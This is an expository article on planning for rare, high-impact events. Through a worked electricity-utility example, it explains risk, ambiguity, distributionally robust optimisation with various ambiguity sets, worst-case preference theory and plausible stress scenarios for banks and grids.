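# Generating rare, high-impact scenarios for robust decisions and turning risk narratives into constraints

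## What the problem is and the terms it needs

Planning for rare, severe events is a part of decision theory and operations research that deals with choices that depend on events seldom or never seen in the data. Grid operators, insurers, banks and governments face such choices. One family of methods uses people or computers to generate scenarios for the missing events, turns those scenarios into a mathematical description of what might happen, and then searches for the decision that does best under the least favourable probabilities the description allows.

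### A utility and its backup plan

Suppose an electricity utility has 20 years of records that show short interruptions but no long regional outage. Its engineers estimate that a long outage would cost 400 million. A backup plan with standby generators and contracts for mobile plant costs 5 million a year and would cut that loss to 40 million.

Let p be the probability of a long outage in any one year, and suppose that p stays the same from year to year and that at most one such outage happens in a year. Without the plan the utility loses 400p million a year on average. With the plan it pays 5 + 40p. The two policies cost the same when

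400p = 5 + 40p, which gives p = 5/360, or about 1.39%.

That is one long outage in 72 years. The plan pays for itself on average only if the true probability is higher than this.

Nobody can tell from the record on which side of 1.39% the truth lies. If p is 0.5%, the chance of 20 years without a long outage is 0.995 to the power of 20, about 90%. At the break-even probability it is 76%. Even at 3%, where the plan is clearly worth buying, the chance of a clean record is still 54%. The clean record therefore favours 0.5% over 3% by less than two to one. (Statisticians can derive an upper limit on p from an event-free record, but after only 20 years that limit is far above 1.39%.)

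Overestimating or underestimating the probability can cost the utility money. If the true probability is 0.2%, its costs average 5.08 million a year with the plan and 0.8 million without it. If the probability is 3%, they average 6.2 million with the plan and 12 million without it.

### The vocabulary

A scenario is one specified way the uncertain quantities could turn out, with or without a story explaining it. "A long regional outage happens this year" is a scenario, and it costs the utility 400 million without the plan and 5 + 40 = 45 million with it. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, based their account of risk on lists of scenarios. The analyst writes one row per scenario, recording what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They add that each row is a category. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and "long regional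 outage" covers both four days and four weeks, so the 400 million is a single figure for a range of outages.

A risk narrative is a written account of how something could go wrong, usually without numbers. Governments publish such narratives. The UK's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the latest public version of an official assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. In the register as it stood in 2024, the Cabinet Office's *Regional failure of the electricity network* described severe winds bringing down overhead cables and floods reaching a substation. It also cited storms Arwen and Eunice, which left thousands of homes without power in the winter of 2021/2022. Another entry, the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, covered a nationwide loss of power, which Great Britain has never experienced. It rated the likelihood as "low"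 and cited a 2019 failure in South America that cut off millions. For the utility, "low" could mean 0.5% or 3%. The average yearly loss without the plan would be 2 million at 0.5% and 12 million at 3%, and the right decisions would be opposite.

The record is the set of past observations available to the decision-maker, here 0 long outages in 20 years. Someone who treats the observed frequency, 0/20, as the probability will estimate the average loss as zero and never buy protection against anything that has not already happened. A policy is the decision, or decision rule, that the utility is choosing. If the utility had followed the policy "buy every year" throughout the record, it would have spent 20 × 5 = 100 million and never used the generators.

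A world model is a simulator, hand-built or learned from data, that produces possible sequences of events and may respond to the policy's actions. If the utility simulates 10,000 years of weather and equipment faults and counts 120 long outages, it gets an estimate of 1.2% a year, which is a reason not to buy. A slightly different assumption about how fast old cables fail might raise the count to 160, which would be a reason to buy.

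Expected loss is the sum, over all scenarios, of probability times damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, gives it in euros per year. With p at 1%, the utility's expected loss is 0.01 × 400 = 4 million a year without the plan and 5 + 0.01 × 40 = 5.4 million with it. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to call this figure "the risk". A certain loss of 4 million every year has the same expected loss as a 1% chance each year of losing 400 million, but only the 400 million loss could bankrupt the company. In their view, the risk is the whole curve of damages and probabilities. They accepted that a decision-maker can reduce the curve to one number, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. A utility that must accept or reject a plan still needs a way to rank its options, so it has to choose which number to use.

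Conditional value at risk (CVaR) focuses on the bad years. It is the average loss in the worst given share of cases, here the worst 10% of years. If p is 2%, the worst ten of every 100 years consist of two with a long outage and eight ordinary ones. CVaR is then (2 × 400 + 8 × 0)/10 = 80 million without the plan and (2 × 45 + 8 × 5)/10 = 13 million with it.

When a single outcome carries a lump of probability, the edge of the worst 10% can fall inside that lump. CVaR then counts only the part needed to fill the 10%, which here is the eight ordinary years (Rockafellar and Royset, 2015, *Superquantile/CVaR Risk Measures*). Two measures with similar names treat the lump differently. "Tail-VaR" includes all of it, so here it averages over every year and gives 8 million. "Mean shortfall" excludes it and gives 400 million. Rare catastrophes nearly always produce such lumps because most years look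 alike, so anyone quoting a tail average should say which one it is.

The break-even point also depends on the choice of measure. Judged by CVaR over the worst 10% of years, the plan is worth buying once p exceeds about 0.139%, a tenth of the earlier figure, because each outage year counts ten times as heavily. The utility's board has to decide how much weight bad years deserve, since that can't be determined from outage data.

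### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

So far p has been a single unknown number, but a decision-maker can know even less than that. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, separates three conditions. Under risk, the decision-maker can list all the relevant possibilities and put a probability on each, as the utility can if it knows that p is 1%. Under ambiguity, she can still list them but has trouble putting probabilities on them, as when one competent engineer says p is 0.5% and another says 3%. Under unawareness, she cannot even conceive of all of them, as when there is some kind of outage that no one has thought of.

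Usage varies between fields. Economists generally use "ambiguity" in Schipper's sense, but Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, use it for vague or inconsistently defined concepts. They use "ignorance" for situations in which nobody can meaningfully give either probabilities or ranges.

Some theorists have denied that ambiguity needs separate treatment. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey certain rules of consistency acts as if she had one definite probability for every event. On that view, the utility should weight its two engineers' estimates and act on the average. It would buy if equal weights gave it an average of 1.75%, but not if weights of 70 to 30 in favour of the lower estimate gave it 1.25%. The decision therefore depends on weights for which the utility may have very little basis.

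The best-known challenge to Savage is a thought experiment from the decision theorist Ellsberg's 1961 paper, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. One ball is drawn at random. Given a choice between winning $100 if it is red and winning $100 if it is black, people very often choose red. If yellow also wins whichever bet they take, the choice becomes "red or yellow" against "black or yellow", and the same people often choose "black or yellow".

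No single set of probabilities fits both answers. Choosing red over black implies that red is more probable than black. Adding the chance of yellow to both bets cannot reverse that order, yet the second answer implies that black is more probable than red. The unknown mixture can explain this pattern. Red has a probability of exactly 1/3, while black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. Someone who rates each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning gives red 1/3 and black 0, then gives red or yellow 1/3 and black or yellow 2/3, so she makes the common choices. Distributionally robust optimisation also judges an option by the worst distribution in a set. Ellsberg himself described a milder attitude, in which people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, but do not expect the worst.

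Ellsberg tried the bets on prominent theorists of his day. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu followed the rules. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, and Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, broke them and stood by his choices. This informal poll of colleagues establishes only that careful people treat a known chance differently from an unknown one, even after reflection, and not that they are right to. Ellsberg also observed that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if the evidence conflicts or its relevance is in doubt. If two detailed consultants' reports disagree about p, the utility may be no better placed than the bettor at the urn.

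Unawareness is harder to deal with, because widening the range of probabilities does not fix it. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics*, note that many theories of uncertainty replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions but still assume that the list of possible states is complete. Suppose the utility's list contains only "no long outage" and "long outage, which the generators soften", but half of all long outages would come from floods that also disable the generators. The plan then saves an average of 180p million a year instead of 360p million, and the break-even probability doubles to 2.78%. Adjusting p within the original list would not reveal this.

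Kaplan and Garrick responded to the objection that every scenario list is incomplete by adding a row called "other" for everything nobody had thought of. They proposed estimating its probability like any other, starting from the fact that no such event has happened yet. They also argued that incompleteness cannot count against one option in particular, since it affects every option. Adding the row makes the gap explicit, but the row has no damage figure, so the utility cannot work out what the plan would save in it. The options also may not be equally exposed, since a plan that relies on generators has its own unlisted ways to fail.

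Ordinary models cannot easily capture this gap because a standard list of states leaves no room for unawareness. Schipper reproduces a short 1998 proof of this by Dekel and colleagues. If a planner is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of her own unawareness, so she does not know that she is ignorant of it. But nobody can ever know that she is unaware of a particular event, so the planner's ignorance of her unawareness holds in every state on the list. In standard models people know whatever holds in every state, so she would have to know of this ignorance, which contradicts the first step.

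Theorists have since built richer models, but according to The Unawareness Project, a research programme on the subject, the field still lacks "a tractable but general theory" of such decisions. In practice, the remedy is often to consult a list that someone else has made. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no, but the people who had put the snake there knew it was. Simulators and language models are useful for the same reason if they can add something to the utility's list that its own staff would have left off.

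### From a fear to a policy

A planner can also choose not to estimate anything. *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) collects more than 110 strategies that practitioners use in several fields, including layered defences, designs that tolerate shocks and contingency plans. Most of them need no precise forecast, which is an advantage when p is so uncertain. The utility can use the list to see what kinds of protection exist, but whether this particular one is worth 5 million a year still depends on how likely and how bad the outage would be. A planner can work that out in six steps.

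1. Propose scenarios. Engineers, risk narratives, a world model or a language model supply ways in which a long outage could come about. They may produce a dozen versions of the same storm and miss the flood that drowns the generators.
2. Check plausibility. The utility compares each proposal with physics, engineering and the record. A check that leans too heavily on the past will throw out real dangers merely because they are new.
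3. Translate the surviving scenarios into constraints. "Both substations fail and repairs take weeks" becomes a set of inequalities that a computer can use. The translator may supply a precise threshold that the narrative never contained.
4. Assign probabilities or ranges. The utility might settle on 0.5% to 3% for p. A scenario can pick up a probability well above 1.39% simply because someone described it vividly.
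5. Solve for a policy. If the utility plans for the worst value in its range, 3%, it compares 12 million with 6.2 million and buys. The answer may then depend entirely on the most extreme and least supported number in the range.
6. Test the policy. The utility tries the plan on outages that played no part in choosing it. If the same model generates both the original scenarios and the test cases, the plan can pass while sharing all of that model's blind spots.

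## Ambiguity sets and the policies they produce

A utility that takes 0.5% to 3% as its range for p, the yearly probability of a long outage, and plans for 3% is already using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in its simplest form. The general problem is

min over policies x of { max over distributions P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)] }.

Z is the uncertain outcome, here whether a long outage occurs during the year. 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, and E_P is the average under the distribution P. The inner maximum is the highest average cost a policy can have under any distribution in 𝒫, and the outer minimum is taken over policies to make that cost as low as possible.

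### A game against an adversary

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that people often read a distributionally robust problem as a zero-sum game. The decision-maker commits to a policy, and a fictitious adversary who has seen it picks the distribution in the ambiguity set 𝒫 that is worst for that policy. A saboteur is close to a literal adversary of this kind, but for storms the adversary is only a modeling device, since the weather does not respond to contracts. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, use one adversary to represent nature, attackers and shifts in the data.

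The best policy can depend on whether the adversary moves after the utility. Suppose the utility's list separates storms from the floods that also disable the generators, and the adversary may divide a total probability ε between the two in any way. Without the plan, the expected loss is 400ε million for any division. If the utility buys the plan, the adversary puts all of ε on floods, and the expected loss is (5 + 400ε) million. Buying the plan is therefore worse at every ε, although it would be much better against storms alone. A planner who thinks that floods cause at most half of long outages has to add that limit to the ambiguity set.

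From here on, the list contains only ordinary years and long outages whose impact the generators can reduce. Both policies cost more as p rises, so the worst case is always the highest p the set allows. The utility buys the generators if that value exceeds the break-even probability of 1.39%.

DRO lies between two older methods. If 𝒫 contains a single distribution, the adversary has no choice and the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation. If that distribution is the clean record, the utility pays nothing for backup. If 𝒫 contains every distribution on the listed outcomes, the adversary puts all the probability on the worst one. This is robust optimisation over an uncertainty set of outcomes, and it would justify paying up to 360 million a year for the plan because it treats the outage as certain.

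Kuhn and colleagues give two reasons for wanting a method between robust and stochastic optimisation. Robust optimisation can be too cautious because it treats every outcome in its set alike. Stochastic optimisation favours options that look good because of errors in the estimated distribution, so the option with the lowest estimated cost is often one whose cost has been underestimated. This effect is known as the optimiser's curse.

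### Four families of set

**Divergence balls.** The KL ball of radius r around a nominal distribution Q contains every distribution P for which

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) ln[P(z)/Q(z)] ≤ r.

The radius is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) calls this a well-known shortcoming, because such a ball leaves out distributions that are often relevant. A KL ball of any finite radius around the utility's record contains only p = 0, so the utility never buys backup.

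The result changes if the nominal distribution comes from somewhere else. Suppose an engineering model puts p at 0.2%. The ball then reaches the break-even probability when

r = 0.0139 ln(0.0139/0.002) + 0.9861 ln(0.9861/0.998) ≈ 0.0151 nats.

At any larger radius the utility buys.

*Adaptive Scenario Generation for KL-DRO Around a Learned Density Model* (Brenner and Amin, 2026) reports an experiment in which a KL ball around the record did not lower a simulated retailer's median cost when demand rose. The retailer orders five products, and each unit of unmet demand costs 100 times the purchase price. The best order depends on the top 1% of demand for each product, which lay above the record's maximum in 85% of records of 16 periods. When demand for every product later rose, the median cost was 647% above the optimum with the KL ball and 643% above it with no hedge.

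Unlike KL, some divergences allow distributions in the ball to give unseen outcomes positive probability. The general form is Σ Q(z) φ(P(z)/Q(z)), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Kuhn and colleagues show that the ball excludes such distributions if φ(t) grows faster than in proportion to t, as it does for KL. For total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event, φ(t) grows only in proportion to t. A total variation ball of radius 1.39% around the clean record therefore reaches break-even. So does a ball of radius 0.0140 nats that limits KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). This KL(Q‖P) ball contains every distribution that gives the actual record a probability of at least 76%, the chance of 20 clean years when p is 1.39%.

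**Wasserstein balls.** If Q and P are two piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance between them is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one pile into the other. The ball contains every P within distance r of Q, including distributions that give probability to outcomes missing from the record. The planner has to specify how far apart outcomes are. If the utility measures them by duration and a long outage lasts ten days, moving probability p from ordinary years to outage years gives a Wasserstein distance of 10p days. The ball around the clean record changes the decision when r reaches 0.139 days, or 3.3 hours. If the planner put the two kinds of year twenty days apart, the decision would change at 6.7 hours.

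In the retailer experiment, a Wasserstein ball cut the excess cost from 643% to 80%. But distance is a poor guide to whether an outcome could happen. Brenner and Amin also planned capacity for the Texas grid, and one of their comparison methods moved recorded days towards higher cost in the same way. When allowed to move them far, it raised demand zone by zone, although on real days each zone's demand moves with the total. Demand reached as much as 2.4 times the highest system demand of 2001–2010.

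**Moment sets.** A moment set fixes or bounds certain averages and allows every distribution that agrees with them. If only the mean μ is fixed and outcomes are non-negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability of reaching a threshold τ to at most μ/τ. Suppose the record shows an average of 4 hours of interruption a year. A ten-day outage lasts 240 hours, so the set allows a probability of up to 4/240, or 1.67%, and the utility buys. In that worst case, all the interruption comes from one ten-day outage every 60 years, unlike a record full of short faults.

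An outage missing from the record can therefore receive weight, but adding more information from the record may remove that weight. If yearly interruptions have a standard deviation of 2 hours, a 240-hour outage is 118 standard deviations above the mean. Chebyshev's inequality then caps its probability at 1/118², about 0.007%, and the utility does not buy. The standard deviation is this small because the record contains no such outage. If p were really 1.39%, the true standard deviation would be about 28 hours.

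**Contamination sets** contain every mixture (1 − ε)Q + εR, where Q is the nominal distribution and R can be any distribution on the listed outcomes. The statistician Peter Huber introduced the idea in the 1960s to describe data in which a fraction ε of observations comes from an arbitrary source. A scenario absent from Q can receive weight up to ε, however far it lies from past experience. If Q is the clean record, the decision changes at ε = 1.39%. If Q already gives the scenario a probability p of 0.2%, the decision changes at 1.19%, because Q supplies the rest of the required probability.

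Contamination sets are the easiest to explain to a board, since ε is the chance that the usual model does not apply. They are also the most sensitive to which scenarios are listed. The worst case assigns all of ε to the scenario with the largest loss, so a meteorite strike can receive all of that probability even if a storm is more likely.

### Solving for the worst distribution

With thousands of scenarios, the adversary has thousands of probabilities to choose. For a KL ball the search reduces to one number. Write L for the loss under a fixed policy, and charge the adversary a price λ for each nat of divergence, so that the adversary maximises E_P[L] − λ KL(P‖Q). The best choice is

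P*(z) = Q(z) exp(L(z)/λ) / E_Q[exp(L/λ)].

This is the exponential tilt. It multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss and then rescales so that the total is 1. Putting P* back into the adversary's objective gives λ ln E_Q[exp(L/λ)]. The remaining step is to find the price at which the adversary uses exactly the permitted radius, which leads to the dual formula

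max E_P[L] = min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_Q[exp(L/λ)] }.

For the utility without the plan, with a nominal p of 0.2% and a radius of 0.0151 nats, the minimising λ is about 205 million. The tilt multiplies the odds of a long outage by exp(400/205), about 7, which raises p from 0.2% to 1.39%. The two terms of the dual are 3.10 and 2.46 million, and their sum, 5.56 million, is 1.39% of 400 million. With the plan, an outage year costs only 40 million more than an ordinary one, so λ falls to about 20.5 million. The worst-case p is still 1.39%, and the worst-case cost is again 5.56 million.

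The exponential makes the method sensitive to loss estimates. At a λ of 205 million, an outage costing 800 million would gain a factor of about 49 instead of 7. (If very large losses are not rare enough, the average of exp(L/λ) is infinite at every λ, and so is the worst case.)

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is also a worst-case expected loss over a set of distributions. For the worst 10% of years, the set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most ten times its nominal probability. If the nominal p is 2%, the adversary raises it to 20%, the most the set allows. At 20%, the expected losses are 80 million without the plan and 13 million with it, matching the CVaR figures found earlier.

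In general, using the average of the worst share α of outcomes allows each outcome's probability to be multiplied by up to 1/α. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) treats the CVaR set as a divergence ball with an unusual, non-smooth φ. Kuhn and colleagues report that any risk measure satisfying a short list of consistency rules and a mild continuity condition equals the worst expected loss over some set of distributions. A board that asks for the average of the worst 10% of years has therefore already chosen an ambiguity set, which gives unseen events zero probability.

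### Policies that act repeatedly

So far the utility has made one decision. If it can renew its contract every six months, it faces a Markov decision process, a model in which a policy picks an action in each state, pays a cost and moves at random to another state. The robust version gives each state s and action a an ambiguity set 𝒫(s, a) for what happens next. The value of a state then satisfies

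V(s) = min over a of { max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[cost + γV(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later costs. A computer starts with any guess for V, applies the equation to every state and repeats until the values settle.

This procedure requires rectangularity, the assumption that the adversary's choice for one state and action never restricts its choices for another. Without it, choosing the worst probabilities for winter might rule out the worst ones for summer, and an equation that handles one state at a time cannot express that dependence. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

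Rectangularity makes policies more cautious. Suppose each half-year of backup costs 2.5 million. The utility believes that a changing climate will raise the outage probability to 1% in either the winter half or the summer half, but not both, and leave the other at 0.2%. The yearly total is 1.2% either way. The expected yearly cost is 4.8 million without backup and 5.48 million with backup for both halves. Buying backup for only one half could raise the expected cost to 6.58 million, if the other half has the 1% probability, so the utility should not buy any.

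A rectangular set leaves out the "not both" condition. The adversary picks 1% in each half, for a yearly total of 2%, which brings the costs to 8 million without backup and 5.8 million with it. The utility now buys backup to guard against a combination it had ruled out.

A rectangular adversary can also choose again at each visit to a state, so a run of quiet winters does not shrink the set. A weaker version of the assumption lets the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state depend on one another. The equation still works in a modified form, but the best policy may need to be randomised.

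### The axioms behind the worst case

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 which preferences amount to judging by the worst distribution. They considered acts, each of which assigns a prize to every state of the world. A prize can be a lottery with known odds. Several of their axioms are standard. These require that the decision-maker can rank all acts consistently, that small changes in an act do not cause jumps in the ranking, and that an act at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.

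Ordinary expected utility assumes an independence axiom, under which someone who prefers f to g must also prefer a mixture of f and any third act h to the same mixture of g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if h gives the same prize in every state. They also assume uncertainty aversion, meaning that if f and g are equally good, tossing a coin to choose between them is at least as good as either.

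Ellsberg's urn shows why someone might accept both changes. A bet on black alone or on yellow alone has an unknown chance of winning. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to back, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the mixture in the urn, so the coin toss is a hedge. Yellow hedges black in the same way in Ellsberg's second pair of bets, which is why adding yellow to both bets can reverse a preference.

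Gilboa and Schmeidler derived maxmin expected utility from these axioms. Anyone who satisfies them acts as if she had a set of distributions and ranked each act by its lowest expected utility over that set. The axioms make this worst-case rule coherent, but they don't determine which set a planner should use, because the set is inferred from her choices. Two planners with identical evidence could satisfy every axiom while using balls with radii of 0.001 and 0.1 nats. A follower of Savage can also reject the uncertainty aversion axiom, on the ground that tossing a coin changes nothing about the urn.

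### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Tsang and Shehadeh's *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* describes a common complaint that worst-case distributions often put all their probability on a few points, even if the true distribution is spread over many. Planners then guard against situations they are unlikely to meet. A related fault, seen in the utility's problem, is that the worst-case rule uses only the top of the range for p. If p could be anywhere from 0 to 2%, the rule compares 8 million with 5.8 million, and the utility buys. It would also buy if every engineer thought 0.1% far more likely but would not rule out 2%.

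Smooth ambiguity, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, takes the rest of the range into account too. The decision-maker assigns weights to the candidate distributions, calculates the expected loss under each, and averages a convex function of those losses so that bad candidates weigh more. With the earlier weights of 70% on the engineer who says 0.5% and 30% on the one who says 3%, plain averaging rejects the plan. If the planner squares the expected losses before averaging, going without the plan scores 0.7 × 2² + 0.3 × 12² = 46 and buying it scores 0.7 × 5.2² + 0.3 × 6.2² = 30.5, so she buys. With squaring, she buys once the higher estimate has more than 18% of the weight, compared with 36% under plain averaging and any weight at all under the worst-case rule. The drawback is that the utility must choose both the weights and the curvature of the function.

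Multiplier preferences, from the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, keep the adversary but replace the fixed radius with a fixed penalty of λ per nat. *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models* (Csiszár and Breuer, 2015) credits Tomasz Strzalecki with the axioms that characterize this rule. Each policy's score is λ ln E_Q[exp(L/λ)], the dual without its first term. With a nominal p of 0.2%, the utility buys protection once λ falls below about 132 million. At that λ, the adversary raises p to 4.0% against the unprotected utility but only to 0.27% against the protected one, because an outage adds so little to the protected utility's loss that distorting the odds further isn't worth the penalty. The same formula describes someone who has no doubts about Q but strongly dislikes large losses, so the purchase would not show whether the utility's board distrusts the model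 or fears bankruptcy.

Tsang and Shehadeh propose mixing belief and ambiguity in a set that contains every distribution (1 − θ)·record + θ·Q, where Q belongs to some ambiguity set. At θ = 0 the planner trusts the record, and at θ = 1 she uses the whole ambiguity set. If the ambiguity set runs from 0 to 3%, the utility buys when θ exceeds 46%. If Q may be any distribution, the mixture is the contamination set again. They prove that under mild assumptions some value of θ gives an unbiased estimate of the best achievable cost, but the utility cannot get that value from the theorem. They also cite earlier disaster-relief simulations by Shehadeh and Tucker, in which such a mixture gave a less conservative plan than full DRO and a better response than planning on the sample alone.

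Minimax regret minimizes the largest avoidable cost rather than the largest cost. A policy's regret at a given p is its cost minus the cost of the best policy for that p. If p lies between 0 and an upper limit u, buying has its largest regret at p = 0, where the utility wastes 5 million. Not buying has its largest regret at p = u, where the utility loses (360u − 5) million more than it needed to. The utility therefore buys only if 360u − 5 exceeds 5, which requires u to be above 2.78%, twice the break-even probability. With u at 2%, the largest regrets are 5 million for buying and 2.2 million for not buying, so the utility does not buy. For two policies like these, the rule amounts to acting on the midpoint of the range, which seems a fair reply to the charge of pessimism.

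Minimizing the largest regret also has a drawback, which is that adding an option the utility rejects can change its choice among the others. Keep u at 2% and suppose an insurer offers a contract that costs 6 million a year and pays 600 million after a long outage. At p = 2%, the contract has an expected cost of 2 million, so the largest regret from doing nothing rises to 6 million. The contract's largest regret is also 6 million, at p = 0, while the backup plan's is still 5 million, so the utility now buys the backup plan.

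The criticism that worst-case policies are too pessimistic is fair when the ambiguity set is wide and its upper end is included only because no one would rule it out. The criticism is much weaker when the set is narrow and the nominal distribution is well reasoned, because the worst case then stays close to the best estimate. The alternatives also depend on inputs that someone has to choose. Smooth ambiguity needs weights, the multiplier rule needs a penalty for departing from the nominal distribution, the mixture needs a value for θ, and minimax regret needs an upper limit.

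### Choosing the radius

Statistical theory offers a principled way to set the radius, which is to make the ball around the record large enough to contain the true distribution for 95% of possible records. Whenever the ball contains the true distribution, the worst-case expected loss is at least as large as the true expected loss for every policy at once, as Kuhn and colleagues explain. The true expected loss of the planner's policy can therefore exceed the worst-case figure only if her record is among the other 5%.

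For Wasserstein balls, this can require a large radius. When the number of uncertain quantities, d, is more than two, halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data. With ten quantities, that is 1,024 times as much. The result assumes that extreme outcomes become rare very quickly, which is doubtful for disasters.

A KL ball around the record cannot contain the true distribution if a possible event is missing from the record. Suppose the true p is 0.5%. A 20-year record has only about a 10% chance of including a long outage, so the ball's coverage cannot exceed about 10%, whatever its radius. The utility would need about 600 years of data to make 95% coverage possible. The theoretical guarantee of good coverage applies as data accumulate, so it is of little use to a planner with a 20-year record.

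Planners often choose the radius by cross-validation instead. They hide part of the record, solve the problem on the rest for several radii, and keep the radius that does best on the hidden part. None of the hidden years in the utility's record has a long outage, so buying costs 5 million in each of them and not buying costs nothing. Cross-validation therefore always picks a radius too small to justify buying.

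Moving the centre of the ball to a fitted or generative model allows for unseen events but loses the guarantee. The ball contains the true distribution only if its radius is at least as large as the model's error, which cannot be determined from the record. Brenner and Amin acknowledge that their own method lacks the guarantee, and they chose its radius empirically.

The utility can also work backwards from the decision. Since 0.0151 nats is enough to justify buying, it can ask whether a nominal estimate of 0.2% could be wrong by that much. If p were really 1.39%, each year of data would on average supply 0.0151 nats of evidence against 0.2%, so building up odds of 20 to 1 would take about 200 years. A 20-year record therefore cannot rule out an error of that size, and a planner who wants protection against every error her data could have missed should buy. Hansen and Sargent set their penalty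 λ by a similar test, asking how easily a statistician could tell the worst distribution from the nominal one.

Used alone, that argument would also justify protecting against implausible events. The reversed KL ball gives a valid limit for an event that has never happened. At 95% confidence, 20 years without the event are compatible with any p up to 13.9%, and the utility would certainly buy at 13.9%. But those 20 years also contain no meteorite strike on the control room, so the same calculation allows a p of up to 13.9% for that event too. Only evidence from physics, engineering or other grids can distinguish the two risks.

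## Scenarios that are both severe and plausible

Banks also have to decide which unprecedented dangers deserve attention when they run stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a given crisis. Much of the work on finding severe but plausible scenarios comes from bank stress testing.

### Two ways a handpicked scenario can fail

In an ordinary stress test, a committee picks a scenario, such as a recession, and analysts calculate the damage. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) warn in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* that the committee may miss a dangerous scenario, often because nothing like it has happened before, which makes the bank look safer than it is. The committee may also choose a scenario so far-fetched that managers do not know whether to act on an alarming result.

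They demonstrated the first failure with model portfolios of 100 one-year loans worth 1 million euros in total, each with an expected profit of about 16,000 euros. Some portfolios held loans in euros and others in Swiss francs. The handpicked scenario was a 3% fall in GDP, a shock of 5.42 standard deviations in their model. For the lower-rated borrowers in francs, it reduced the bank's expected profit by only 51 euros. The researchers then searched every scenario that was at least as plausible and found one with an expected loss of 98,101 euros, more than the roughly 80,000 that regulators would require the bank to hold as capital. The GDP scenario was much less misleading for the lower-rated borrowers in euros, where expected profit was 14,249 euros in that scenario and 13,291 in the worst one that was at least as plausible.

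### Plausibility is not probability

We need a definition of "equally plausible" that doesn't rely on the probability of a single scenario. Suppose the utility describes the stormiest week of each year by its peak wind w and its river level r, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Both variables are continuous, so every exact pair of values has probability zero. A range of values can have positive probability, but that probability depends on how wide the analyst makes the range.

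Breuer and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance instead:

d = √[(s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)].

Here s is the scenario, μ is the average outcome and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The larger the distance, the less plausible the scenario. For the two weather factors, with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d² = (w² − 2ρwr + r²)/(1 − ρ²).

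Let ρ be 0.5, since storms tend to bring both wind and rain. A wind of 3 with the river at its average level has a distance of 3.46. If the river is also high, at 1.5, the distance falls to 3. The week with the high river is worse for the utility but more plausible, because strong wind usually comes with high water.

The figure of 1.5 is the average river level in weeks when the wind is 3. Breuer and colleagues show that, for the family of distributions they use, which includes the Gaussian, a scenario that fixes only some of the factors is most plausible when the others take their expected values given the fixed ones. Analysts who leave the other factors at today's values make their scenarios less plausible than necessary.

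Turning a distance into a probability takes further assumptions. Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull (2026), in *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios*, suggest reporting the probability of a shock at least as far from the average as the scenario. With two Gaussian factors, this probability is exp(−d²/2) for a scenario at distance d. The probability includes shocks in every direction, even unusually calm and dry weeks, so it is not the chance of serious damage.

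### Two searches that mirror each other

Suppose that the number of power lines out of service in the stormiest week exceeds its average by

L = 5w + 3r,

and that a long outage begins if L reaches 20. The utility can search for a dangerous scenario in two ways. A maximum-loss search finds the largest L among scenarios with a distance of at most k. A reverse stress test fixes the bad outcome, L = 20, and finds the scenario with the smallest distance that produces it.

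On a graph of wind against river level, scenarios at equal distance form an ellipse and scenarios with equal damage form a straight line. Both searches end where an ellipse just touches a line. If the line cut through the ellipse, some point inside would cause the same damage at a smaller distance. At the point of contact the two curves have the same slope, which requires Σ⁻¹s to be proportional to the damage coefficients a = (5, 3). The scenario s is then proportional to

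Σa = (5 + 0.5 × 3, 0.5 × 5 + 3) = (6.5, 5.5).

The standard deviation of L is √(aᵀΣa) = √(25 + 9 + 15) = 7 lines. The greatest damage within distance k is therefore 7k lines, and the smallest distance that produces damage ℓ is ℓ/7. With k = 3, the maximum-loss search gives 21 lines, at a wind of 2.79 and a river level of 2.36. The reverse stress test gives a wind of 2.65 and a river level of 2.24, at a distance of 2.86. Both scenarios lie in the same direction from the average, and a maximum-loss search with k = 2.86 would return the same scenario as the reverse stress test.

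An engineer who handpicked a wind of 3 with a normal river would see 15 lines fail and no long outage. Her scenario is less damaging and less plausible than the one from the reverse stress test. She could also miss a fault in the backup plan. If the standby generators are on ground that floods when the river is 2 standard deviations above average, the most plausible storm that causes a long outage also disables them.

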